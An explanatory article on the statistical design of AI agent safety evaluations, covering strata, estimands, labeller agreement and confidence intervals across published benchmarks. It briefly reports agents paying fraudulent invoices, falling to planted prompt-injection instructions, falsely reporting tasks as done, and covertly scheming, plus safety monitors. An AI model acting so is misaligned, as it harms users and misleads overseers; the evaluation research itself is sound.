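# Statistical design of safety evaluations for AI agents: strata, sample sizes and pooled estimates

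## What an agent safety evaluation measures

In an agent safety evaluation, evaluators put an AI agent through prepared situations and count how often it does something unsafe. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can read and send email, make payments, run code or browse the web, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Evaluators usually report the result as one percentage, such as unsafe behavior in 20% of cases. The meaning of that percentage depends on the test's statistical design: which situations it includes, how many of each kind, how many times the agent attempts each one, and how the evaluators combine the results.

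Agent safety evaluations use a small number of tasks to represent everything an agent could encounter in a mailbox, a bank account or a web browser. Among the current evaluations that *ShellBench* (2026) lists, AgentDojo has 97 tasks, OS-Harm 150, OpenAgentSafety 356 and ST-WebAgentBench 375.

### One scenario, from set-up to verdict

A scenario is one test situation: a task, a set of tools, a starting state of the environment and a rule for what counts as unsafe. In an invented example, the user asks the agent to pay the invoices that came in this week. The starting state is a simulated mailbox with five invoices, a list of suppliers with their bank details, and a company account with enough money in it. Four invoices are legitimate. The fifth has a known supplier's name on it but asks for payment to a new account, and the sender's address is one letter off. A run is unsafe if the agent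 sends money to the new account before confirming the change with the user or the real supplier.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks with harmless instructions. The danger is either in the environment, such as scam emails, or arises from what the agent does while carrying out the task.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are short structured requests such as "list this week's messages". A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each request in the simulated environment and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so the same model in a different harness is a different test subject. In the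 invoice scenario, the agent lists the messages, opens the invoices, looks up each supplier and pays four of the invoices, but the account numbers for the fifth do not match. In one run the agent stops and asks the user, while in another it pays and reports that all five invoices are settled.

The grader then decides whether the run was safe. A grader can be a program, another model or a person, and any of them can be wrong. Here a few lines of code would be enough to check the payment log for a transfer to the new account. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, a reassuring closing note is not evidence of where the money went.

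Whether a run counts as unsafe depends on the evaluation's rule. Suppose an agent orders a fraudulent payment, but the payment tool returns an error and no money moves. Ding and colleagues use an outcome rule, which counts a run as unsafe only if it produces a concrete harm. An agent that opens a phishing page but types nothing into it therefore counts as safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan long tasks, also counts an attempt at a high-impact unsafe action as a failure. The same failed payment is thus safe under the first rule and unsafe under the second. The *LPS-Bench* specification also leaves permission checks out of the simulated tools, so only the agent's own judgement can prevent harm. This is a sensible way to study judgement, but the resulting figure does not estimate losses at a company whose bank queries unusual transfers.

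### Failure rates at three levels

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the invoice scenario can end differently. Each scenario therefore has its own failure rate, the probability that a run by this agent is unsafe. Evaluators can't observe that probability directly, so they estimate it by the share of runs that are unsafe. For example, 3 unsafe runs out of 10 give an estimate of 30%.

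Each run belongs to a scenario, and each scenario belongs to a stratum, a group that the designer defines before testing. An example is "payments, high risk", where the risk level grades how severe the harm would be. The failure rate of a stratum is the average of its scenarios' failure rates, weighted equally unless the designer decides otherwise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same three levels under other names. They call one attempt a "sample", one task an "instance", and the level above, roughly a stratum, a "scenario", which makes their paper easy to misread alongside others.

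The third level is a population of scenarios, meaning all the situations of interest, most of which are in no test. Some situations come up more often than others, so the failure rate of a population is a weighted average. If scenario *i* comes up with probability *wᵢ* and has failure rate *pᵢ*, then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where the weights add up to 1.

Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a successful attack if any run was harmful. By this measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 73.0% of the tasks. Its per-run failure rate on the same tasks could be anywhere from 24.3% (one harmful run in every failed task) to 73.0% (three harmful runs in every failed task). A scenario with a true failure rate of 30% will show at least one unsafe run in three about 66% of the time. Counting this way makes sense if even one harmful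 run is unacceptable, but the result is not comparable with a per-run rate from another benchmark.

### The task mix is part of the result

Milletarì and Kundu show how much the weights matter with an example population of two tasks, which come up with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The agent succeeds on the common task with probability 0.2 and on the rare one with probability 0.8. Its success rate in the population is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so its failure rate is 0.65.

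If the task frequencies are swapped and the agent stays the same, the success rate becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the failure rate drops from 65% to 35%. A benchmark with one copy of each task would give a failure rate of 50%. Each of these three failure rates is correct for a different population of tasks. Extra runs would not move the benchmark's 50% towards the original population's 65%, because they only make the estimates of the two success rates, 0.2 and 0.8, more precise.

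The overall failure rate in real benchmarks also depends on the mix of tasks. In OS-Blind, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 80% of the 20 tasks with risky financial links and 44% of the 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups, by the any-of-three count. Its failure rate across all 70 tasks was 54%, but it would have been 70% with 50 link tasks and 20 pop-up tasks if the rate for each type had stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the split of 20 to 50 reflects how often a working agent meets either hazard.

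### Three things the percentage could be about

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrowed the idea for AI testing from international guidelines on clinical trials. Their version has four parts: a population, a way of acquiring and handling the data, a metric, and a way of aggregating the metric over the population. For the invoice scenario, the metric is the rule about the new account, and the aggregation is the choice of weights. Data handling includes consequential choices, such as whether to count a run that crashes before the fifth invoice as safe or exclude it.

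The choice of population gives an agent safety evaluation three possible estimands.

The narrowest quantity is the agent's failure rate on the fixed scenarios in the test. The data alone can support a claim about this rate if the runs are independent, the agent stays the same throughout and the grader is right. The only uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the runs, and evaluators can make it as small as they like by running each scenario more times.

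A wider estimand is the failure rate on all scenarios of this kind, including ones nobody has written. Most readers of a safety report want at least this much. Estimating it from the test data requires the additional assumption that the tested scenarios are a fair sample of their kind. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* made the same distinction for ordinary question-and-answer tests. It separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", across the broader universe of similar questions, and treats the two as needing different calculations.

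The broadest measure is the failure rate in deployment, the share of real jobs in which the agent does harm. Estimating it from test results requires further, mostly non-statistical assumptions. The mix of situations, tools, permissions and safeguards must match real use, and the agent must behave in the test as it would at work. This last condition is one reason the *LPS-Bench* specification forbids any hint of testing in tool outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, classes these requirements under predictive and ecological validity. It adds that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while systematically under-covering its target.

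Base rates alone can make the deployment figure differ from the others by orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent pays 20% of suspicious invoices, and one invoice in 500 is suspicious. It then makes a fraudulent payment on 4 invoices in every 10,000. The test provides the 20%, but the one in 500 has to come from another source. That rate may also change, because fraudsters will send more invoices if they learn that the agent pays.

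### Standard error and confidence interval

Even for scenarios of this kind, with every assumption granted, a test of 50 scenarios will not hit the true rate exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed a simple way to say how far off it might be. Suppose that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a far larger set that nobody sees, which Miller calls a super-population. Another draw would have produced other questions and a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter around the true rate. When the agent attempts each scenario once and the verdict is safe or unsafe, the estimate is

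SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* the number of scenarios. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it.

Suppose the stratum "payments, high risk" has 50 scenarios and the agent fails 10 of them. The observed failure rate is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. With 200 scenarios and the same failure rate, the interval would run from 14.5% to 25.5%, so quadrupling the number of scenarios halves the width. The formula is an approximation, and a poor one for small strata or rates close to zero. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If many teams each drew their own scenarios and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

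The interval describes uncertainty about a particular estimand. Suppose the agent always fails the same 10 of those 50 scenarios and never fails the other 40. Repeating the test will always give a failure rate of 20%, so there is no uncertainty about the rate on these fixed scenarios. The rate across all scenarios of this kind is still uncertain, because a fresh batch of 50 might contain 6 that the agent fails, or 15. Miller's formula is designed to measure this uncertainty about the wider set of scenarios. If it is applied to the fixed scenarios alone, the interval is too wide, as NIST notes about the simple average. NIST also points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the universe of similar questions.

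### Nobody drew the scenarios at random

One objection is that the super-population doesn't exist, because people make up the scenarios rather than sampling them. Two experts designed all 300 OS-Blind tasks by hand, and they had no list of possible office mishaps to sample from. This practice is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that developers had handcrafted new items in 43.3% of them. Random sampling was used in 17.1% and was the only method in 7.0%.

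Some evaluations deliberately use an unrepresentative set of tasks. Anthropic advises teams that are starting out to collect 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, using bug trackers and support queues as sources. This is good advice for finding and fixing faults, but the failure rate on these tasks will tend to overstate the rate in ordinary work, because they were chosen from the agent's past failures. A test set can also understate the failure rate if it omits hazards that its writers didn't think of.

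Milletarì and Kundu treat tasks as independent draws from a task population. They call this "a modeling assumption" and warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model.

What is left of the interval depends on the estimand. For the fixed scenarios the objection has no force, since the runs really are random even if the scenarios are not. For scenarios of this kind, the interval survives in a conditional form: it describes how much the result would move if the same writers, working to the same brief, had independently produced a different batch. That is worth knowing. An agent that fails 10 of 50 scenarios and one that fails 13 of 50 are hard to tell apart even on this generous assumption, and a reader who sees only 20% and 26% will probably rank them. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests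 to compare results. For deployment, the interval leaves out the mismatch between the test and the world, which may well be the largest error of all, so it is best read as a rough minimum of the uncertainty. (Rough, because writers who deliberately spread their scenarios over many types can end up with less scatter than a random draw would have.)

Designers can introduce real randomness by generating scenarios from a template. For the invoice scenario, a program can randomly choose the supplier, the amount and the trick. The super-population then exists and the interval has its textbook meaning, but it applies only to scenarios the template can generate. Ding and colleagues avoided templates because, they argue, templates limit coverage of everyday situations. As a middle course, Bean and colleagues recommend defining the space of tasks first, then sampling from it at random or within strata.

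## Dividing test scenarios by tool category and risk level

For an agent with tools, the obvious way to divide test scenarios into strata is a grid with tool categories as rows and risk levels as columns. Each cell is a stratum, such as "payments, high risk". Deliberately writing scenarios for each cell makes it hard to overlook a whole kind of hazard, and it lets evaluators report where an agent fails as well as how often.

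In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a severe weakness that was not visible in the overall percentage. They tested agents that work with files, commands and online services. The user's request is always harmless, but an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads while doing the task. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 60 of 1,350 runs (4.44%). Seventeen of those successes came from one of the benchmark's 45 cells, where the planted instructions arrived over the network and aimed to delete or corrupt a critical asset. That cell had only 30 runs, so the attack succeeded in more than half of them.

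### Choosing the tool categories

The designer starts by listing the tools the agent will have when deployed and grouping those that can do similar harm. Two brands of email program belong in the same category, but reading mail and sending mail may need separate ones because only sending can leak a document. Each scenario must go into exactly one category, or some scenarios will count twice and the weights of the strata will no longer add up to 1.

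That rule is awkward for agents, because realistic tasks mix tools. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, with office tasks such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund. Each of the nine kinds of work it lists involves two to five tool servers. The file system appears in seven of the nine and email in six, so an "email" row and a "files" row would hold mostly the same tasks.

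One solution is to classify each scenario by the tool through which the harm would happen. The invoice scenario offers both email and payments, but it belongs under payments because the loss occurs when the agent sends money. Kuang and colleagues instead give each case two labels. The first is the entry point, the interface through which the hazard reaches the agent. The nine entry points include session memory, file input and output, network access and command execution. The second is the effect, which is one of five: disclosing information, gaining unauthorized access, tampering with data, destroying an asset or exhausting a resource. Under this scheme, the hazard in the invoice scenario would enter through email, whatever tool the agent used afterwards.

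Any such scheme needs tie-breaking rules. Kuang and colleagues count only the direct technical effect, so overwriting a configuration file is data tampering even if a service crashes as a result. In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) assign each test case to the risk it is most likely to trigger, though they acknowledge that some cases involve several. Both rules keep the groups separate but discard some information about each case.

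### Grading the risk

Risk level, meaning how much harm a failure would cause, is easy to confuse with difficulty, meaning how likely the agent is to fail. A scenario with a crude scam that no current agent falls for is still high risk if falling for it would empty the company account.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 behavioral benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only two weight failures by severity: ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulates the tools, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Without severity weights or separate risk levels, an unnecessary notification counts as much as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

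The usual criteria for risk level are severity, reversibility and reach. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) scores each tool function on similar criteria: the sensitivity of its required inputs, the type of operation (irreversible ones are riskier), and how far the effects of a malfunction would spread. A model assigns the scores in advance and a database stores them, so each function needs grading only once.

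The same tool can carry different levels of risk in different scenarios. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER*, a benchmark for coding agents, that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. Xia and colleagues note that the risk of sending a message depends on what it contains, so they also score the user's instruction and its combination with the tool. A designer should therefore grade the whole scenario, including its starting state.

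A hypothetical rubric scores each scenario 0, 1 or 2 on severity, irreversibility and reach. A total of 0 or 1 is low risk, 2 or 3 is medium, and 4 to 6 is high.

| What happens if the agent fails | Severity | Irreversibility | Reach | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It books the wrong meeting room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| It emails a wrong delivery date to 500 customers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Medium |
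| It pays a fraudulent invoice from the company account | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | High |
| It unlocks the user's front door for a stranger | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Medium |

The last row shows a weakness of adding points. The door can be locked again and only one household is affected, so the scenario gets two zeros and its total understates a serious danger. An extra rule can fix this, such as classifying any scenario with a risk of bodily injury as high risk regardless of its total.

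Evaluators must assign each scenario's risk level before the run, because severity measured afterwards depends on how the agent behaved. Kuang and colleagues also report a harm score, a model's rating of each run from 0 to 10 based on what the agent did. The mean was 3.96 for information disclosure and 2.10 for resource exhaustion. Harmless runs score 0, so a low mean can reflect mild harm or rare harm. If evaluators used this score to sort runs into risk levels, safe runs would land in the low-risk group and harmful runs in the high-risk group, whatever the scenario.

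The scenarios also need to cover the whole risk scale. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each instruction's risk from 1 to 10 and excluded everything below 7, leaving instructions with an average rating of 8.23. This cutoff suits a collection of dangerous requests, but it leaves no low-risk scenarios to compare them with.

### Labelling the scenarios and measuring agreement

Once the categories and rubric are written down, at least two people should label every scenario independently, without seeing each other's labels, the author's intended label or any test results. The designer then measures how well they agree, clarifies definitions that caused trouble, settles the remaining disagreements and freezes the labels before the runs begin.

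The plain percentage of agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here *Pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two people grade 100 scenarios, and each calls 50 of them low risk, 30 medium and 20 high. By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of the scenarios. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.68.

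Kappa depends heavily on how the labels are spread. If both people call 90 scenarios high risk and 10 medium, chance agreement is already 0.82. Agreeing on 90 of the 100 scenarios then gives a kappa of only 0.44, even though they agree more often than in the first example. The raw percentage is therefore worth reporting too, along with a table of which labels people confused. For ordered risk levels, weighted kappa counts a low-versus-high disagreement as worse than a medium-versus-high one.

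For EvoRiskBench, Kuang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers with backgrounds in AI, security and agent development to classify 11 scenarios, six by entry point and five by effect, without seeing the intended labels. Fleiss' kappa is the usual measure of agreement among more than two labellers. It takes *Pₒ* as the share of pairs of labellers who agree, averaged over the scenarios. Kappa was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects, and the majority chose the intended label for every scenario.

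Agreement was weakest for one of the effects, where 75% of the volunteers chose the majority label. Agreement between pairs of volunteers is lower than that. If 15 of 20 people choose the same label and the other five choose among the four remaining labels, only 56% to 61% of all pairs agree.

The study supports the definitions more than the labels of the benchmark's 450 cases. Its six scenarios can represent at most six of the nine entry points, so at least three went unchecked. The authors also picked the scenarios as representative examples, which should be easier to classify than borderline cases. Only 75% of the volunteers saw no obvious gap in the list of entry points. A stronger check would draw two cases at random from each of the 45 cells and have people label those 90 blind.

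Agreement is also weak evidence of reliability if the second labeller has seen the first one's answer. Li and colleagues had one author judge which risks each benchmark covers, then asked three language models to review the resulting matrix. The models suggested no changes to 99.1% of the 450 entries. Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models started from existing labels.

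Labelling errors bias the estimated failure rate in a cell. Suppose an agent fails 10% of high-risk scenarios and 30% of low-risk ones, perhaps because it takes more care when money is involved. If one in ten scenarios in the high-risk cell really belongs in the low-risk cell, the expected failure rate in the high-risk cell is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% instead of 10%, and more runs won't remove the difference.

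Deleting every scenario that people disagree about gives a clean dataset, but it removes ambiguous situations, which may be the ones in which an agent misjudges the risk. Xia and colleagues kept only instructions that all three annotators judged valid and risky, and their quality checks removed about 30% of the candidates. A designer can instead settle the label by discussion, mark the scenario as disputed, and report the failure rate with and without the disputed scenarios.

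### How the cells multiply

Eight tool categories and three risk levels make 24 cells. Dividing 480 scenarios evenly among them puts 20 in each cell, which is enough for only a rough failure rate. Dividing the scenarios again by who is malicious (no one, only someone other than the user, or the user) would make 72 cells, with an average of fewer than seven scenarios each.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) uses these three kinds of intent alongside eight risk categories and five tools. A full grid would have 120 cells, so the paper's 356 tasks would average about three per cell, even if each task belonged to only one tool.

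Some cells may have too few plausible scenarios to keep separate. Few calendar mistakes are grave, so "calendar, high risk" may have only three, and the designer can merge it with "calendar, medium risk". One or two such mergers add few scenarios to the other cells, since 22 cells would still have only about 22 each. Using two risk levels instead of three helps more, giving 16 cells of 30. Reducing the eight tool categories to five instead gives 15 cells of 32.

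Merging cells makes the combined failure rate depend on the mix of scenarios. Dropping a cell is more drastic because it changes the estimand. The evaluation no longer covers that kind of situation, and evaluators have to disclose this in the report. If a cell is rare but severe, it is better to keep it and publish the count, such as 2 unsafe runs out of 3, than to drop it or convert the count to a percentage.

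Evaluators must settle the grid of tool categories and risk levels, including any merged cells, before anyone sees the results. If they merge two cells because the failure rates look alike, the grid will depend on the particular agent they tested and on chance variation in that sample.

### The grids of published evaluations

Published evaluations rarely use a full grid of tools and risk levels. Most group their scenarios by type of harm, and they arrive at the group sizes in different ways. In the table, averages are total scenarios divided by the number of groups, and the ToolEmu figures come from Li and colleagues. Unlike the others, *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests safety monitors, which are given recorded agent runs and must decide when to interrupt.

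| Evaluation | Scenarios | Groups | Scenarios per group | Origin of the group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | 8 risk categories | 250 | Fixed and equal |
| SafeToolBench | 1,200 | 4 harm types, each with one or several apps | 150 | Fixed and equal |
| EvoRiskBench | 450 | 9 entry points × 5 effects | 10 | Fixed and equal |
| SABER | 716 | 3 origins of risk × 8 task categories | 30 on average | Collected seeds plus template copies |
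| OpenAgentSafety | 356 | 8 risk categories, also divided by tool and intent | 45 per risk category on average | Variants of 80 seed tasks |
| PASTABench | 1,139 recorded runs | 13 subcategories in 5 categories | 88 per subcategory on average | What remained after filtering |
| ToolEmu | 144 | 9 risk categories, 36 toolkits | 16 per category and 4 per toolkit on average | Averages only |
| Singapore and Korea | 12 | 5 overlapping risk types | No separate groups | Types partly defined after the runs |

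Zhang and colleagues first assembled 876 cases, mostly from existing datasets, but some categories had too few. They then used language models to help write another 1,124, bringing each of the eight categories to 250. The designers chose these equal counts, which therefore don't show how common the risks are. One category, the production of unsafe information, involves no tools, so a grid of tool categories would need an extra row for this eighth of the benchmark.

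Groups of equal size can also differ in variety. In SafeToolBench, the 150 single-app instructions about privacy leaks draw on 73 different tool functions, while the 150 about physical injury draw on only 31. An agent's result in the physical injury group therefore depends more on how it handles a few particular functions.

EvoRiskBench has the most complete grid, but its cells contain only attacks that had already worked on one agent. Kuang and colleagues replayed each candidate three times with a fixed agent, kept it if the attack succeeded at least twice, and otherwise revised it. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* passes this filter with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a candidate with a 20% success rate passes about 10% of the time and one with an 80% success rate passes about 90%. This collects working attacks efficiently, but the failure rate in a cell will tend to exceed the rate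 for all attacks of that type.

Sun and colleagues drew situations from three existing datasets, had a model generate an agent run for each, and labelled the hazards afterwards, with no quota for any category. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the runs independently, with a kappa of 0.756, and human checkers agreed with their labels 90.4% of the time. The number of runs in each subcategory therefore depends on what the source datasets contained and which runs passed the checks.

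In the joint institutes' test, the five risk types can't serve as strata. Baek and colleagues began with three: failing to recognize sensitive data, sending information to the wrong audience, and breaking a data-handling policy. After reading what the agents had done, they added two more, taking more data than necessary and going beyond the permitted systems. One task can involve several types, and even without that overlap, 12 tasks would average fewer than three per type. The test had 720 runs (12 tasks, three models, two separately built test environments and 10 runs each), but repeating a task doesn't add a new situation to its group, so the 12 tasks are best read as case studies.

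None of the evaluations that explain their group sizes bases them on how often each situation occurs in real use. Baek and colleagues chose tasks that resemble common deployments but made no claim about frequencies. A designer could assign scenarios in proportion to the tool use recorded in a company's logs, but rare and severe cells would then get very few scenarios. The choice between equal and proportional numbers depends on the budget.

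Readers often can't reconstruct the groups. Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 entries in their catalogue (the 40 benchmarks plus five related resources) lack a count of tasks or of tools. The true number of omissions is probably somewhat lower, because their table uses the same dash for "not reported" and "not applicable". Without these counts, readers can't calculate the average cell size or tell which cells are empty.

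Counting benchmarks per risk category can mislead in a similar way. Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks that focus mainly on how several agents interact, more than for any other category, but all nine run in sandboxes and give the agents a fixed set of tools. They found no benchmark that focuses mainly on robustness, which includes behaving consistently when someone rewords a request.

### Why the groups must exist before the run

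A scenario's stratum should depend on the tools the scenario offers. Sorting runs by the tools the agent chose to use can reverse a result.

Suppose 100 invoice scenarios give an agent both email and payment tools. A cautious agent emails the supplier in 60 of them without paying. In the other 40 it pays, and 10 of those payments go to a fraudster. A careless agent pays in all 100 scenarios, and 20 of those payments go to a fraudster.

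| | Cautious agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in scenarios that offer payments | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Failure rate in runs that used payments | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The first row shows that the cautious agent causes half as many losses. It looks worse in the second row because that calculation leaves out its 60 safest decisions. The "runs that used payments" also cover different scenarios for each agent, so the two percentages don't describe the same test.

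OpenAgentSafety is a real example of a group that forms during the run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculate unsafe rates only for runs in which the agent reached the hazard. According to the model that graded the runs, between 35% and 49% of tasks ended before that point, depending on the agent, often because the agent failed to navigate a website or log in. The restriction is reasonable for measuring how an agent responds to a hazard once it reaches one. But it changes the comparison between agents, as multiplying out the published rates shows.

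| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent reached the hazard | 65.2% | 51.1% |
| Unsafe rate among those tasks | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| Unsafe rate among all tasks | 34.3% | 32.1% |

The published measure counts only tasks in which the agent met the hazard. On that measure, DeepSeek-R1 is about ten points worse than GPT-5, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. Over all 356 tasks, DeepSeek-R1 is about two points better, too small a gap to mean much. Some of its apparent safety is incompetence, since an agent that can't download a file can't leak it. The published measure isn't a clean comparison of judgement either, because GPT-5 met the hazard in about 232 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in about 182, and the tasks where only GPT-5 met it may well differ from the rest.

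The same problem affects claims about particular tools. Li and colleagues cite OpenAgentSafety for unsafe rates of 59–75% with web browsing, the highest for any tool. The framework gives agents a browser, a file system, a command line, a Python interpreter and a messaging tool, so tasks can't be grouped by which tools are available. They can still be grouped in advance by the tools they were built around, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed each seed task for a combination of tools and kept that combination in its variants. If "web browsing" means tasks built around the browser, the group has the same starting tasks for every agent. If it means runs in which the agent opened the browser, the figure has the same flaw as the second row of the invoice table.

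Even with the planned grouping, some runs never reach the hazard. Failed web navigation is one of the main reasons runs stop early, so excluding these runs probably removes an especially large share of browsing tasks. The 59–75% figure is therefore weak evidence that browsing itself makes agents less safe, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues plausibly suggest that it does so because web pages overload the agent's context.

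A direct test would run the same scenarios with and without the tool. Li and colleagues describe one such result from a study of scheming, in which agents covertly pursue their own goals. Removing a single tool in that study cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. The experimenters decided which tools were available, so the agent's choices couldn't determine which group a run belonged to.

When evaluators do need a rate among only the runs in which the agent encountered the hazard, they should also publish the number of runs in which it didn't. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never took the step it refers to, leave it out of the safety score, and report how often this happened. In the Korean institute's runs of its own six tasks, 4.6% of the criteria were not applicable for one model and 19.1% for another. The two models' safety scores were 83.8%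 and 80.2%, and the second score covers a noticeably smaller share of the criteria.

Groups formed after the run still help developers diagnose and fix failures. Zhang and colleagues read 4,000 records of agent behavior before settling on their ten failure modes, which include calling a tool with missing information and trusting a tool's output without checking it. To measure how often an agent fails in one of these ways, evaluators can write new scenarios that provoke that failure, label them in advance, and make them a stratum in the next test.

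## How many scenarios one stratum needs

Whether the 24-cell grid's 20 scenarios per stratum are enough depends on what the evaluators want to claim. They are enough to show that an agent often pays fraudulent invoices, but not that it almost never does, even if it passes all 20.

The sample sizes below are for the simplest case, in which one agent runs once on each scenario in one stratum and the scenarios are independent. Repeated runs of a scenario, or scenarios built from a shared template, provide less information than the same number of independent scenarios, so evaluations that use them need larger samples.

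### Planning for a margin of error

For Miller's 95% confidence interval to extend a distance *d* to either side of the observed failure rate, evaluators set

d = z √( p(1 − p) / n )

and solve for the number of scenarios:

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

Here *z* is 1.96 and *p* is the expected failure rate. For an expected rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 245.9, so the stratum needs 246 scenarios.

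| Expected failure rate | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 73 | 203 |
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

The first cell is empty because a margin of 10 points around 5% would run from −5% to 15%.

The formula requires a guess at the rate the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can base the guess on a pilot or on results for an earlier version of the agent. Without either, 50% is the cautious choice, because p(1 − p) is largest there. A wrong guess can make the estimate less precise than planned. If evaluators plan 139 scenarios for a failure rate of 10% and the agent fails 20% of them, the margin is 6.6 points instead of 5.

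For rare failures, a relative margin is more useful than one in percentage points, since an estimate of "1%, give or take 5 points" is almost uninformative. To estimate a small rate p to within half its size, d is p/2 and the formula becomes roughly n = 15.4 / p. That is about 1,500 scenarios for a failure rate of 1% and about 15,000 for 0.1%.

### Intervals for small samples

Miller's textbook interval works badly in small strata and at rates near zero because it relies on the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, but with only a few failures the distribution is lopsided. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so an agent that fails 0 of 50 scenarios gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. With one to three failures in 50, the interval extends below zero.

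*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a 20-question LangChain test, in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

The interval also misses the true rate too often, which is a more serious problem than an impossible interval because it is harder to notice. If an agent's true failure rate is 2%, it will pass all 50 scenarios in 36% of samples (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364), and each time the interval will run from 0% to 0% and miss the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 64% of the time.

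Three other intervals avoid this. Write *k* for the number of failures and p̂ for the observed rate k/n.

The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself instead of from p̂. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, or zero if there were no failures. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and usually more often, which makes it somewhat wide.

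The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

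| Failures in 50 scenarios | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 2 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 1.2% to 13.5% |
| 10 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 10.0% to 33.7% | 11.3% to 33.1% |

The three alternatives barely differ. With 10 failures, even the textbook interval is only a couple of percentage points off, but with two failures its upper end is about four points too low. That error could make an agent look safer than it is.

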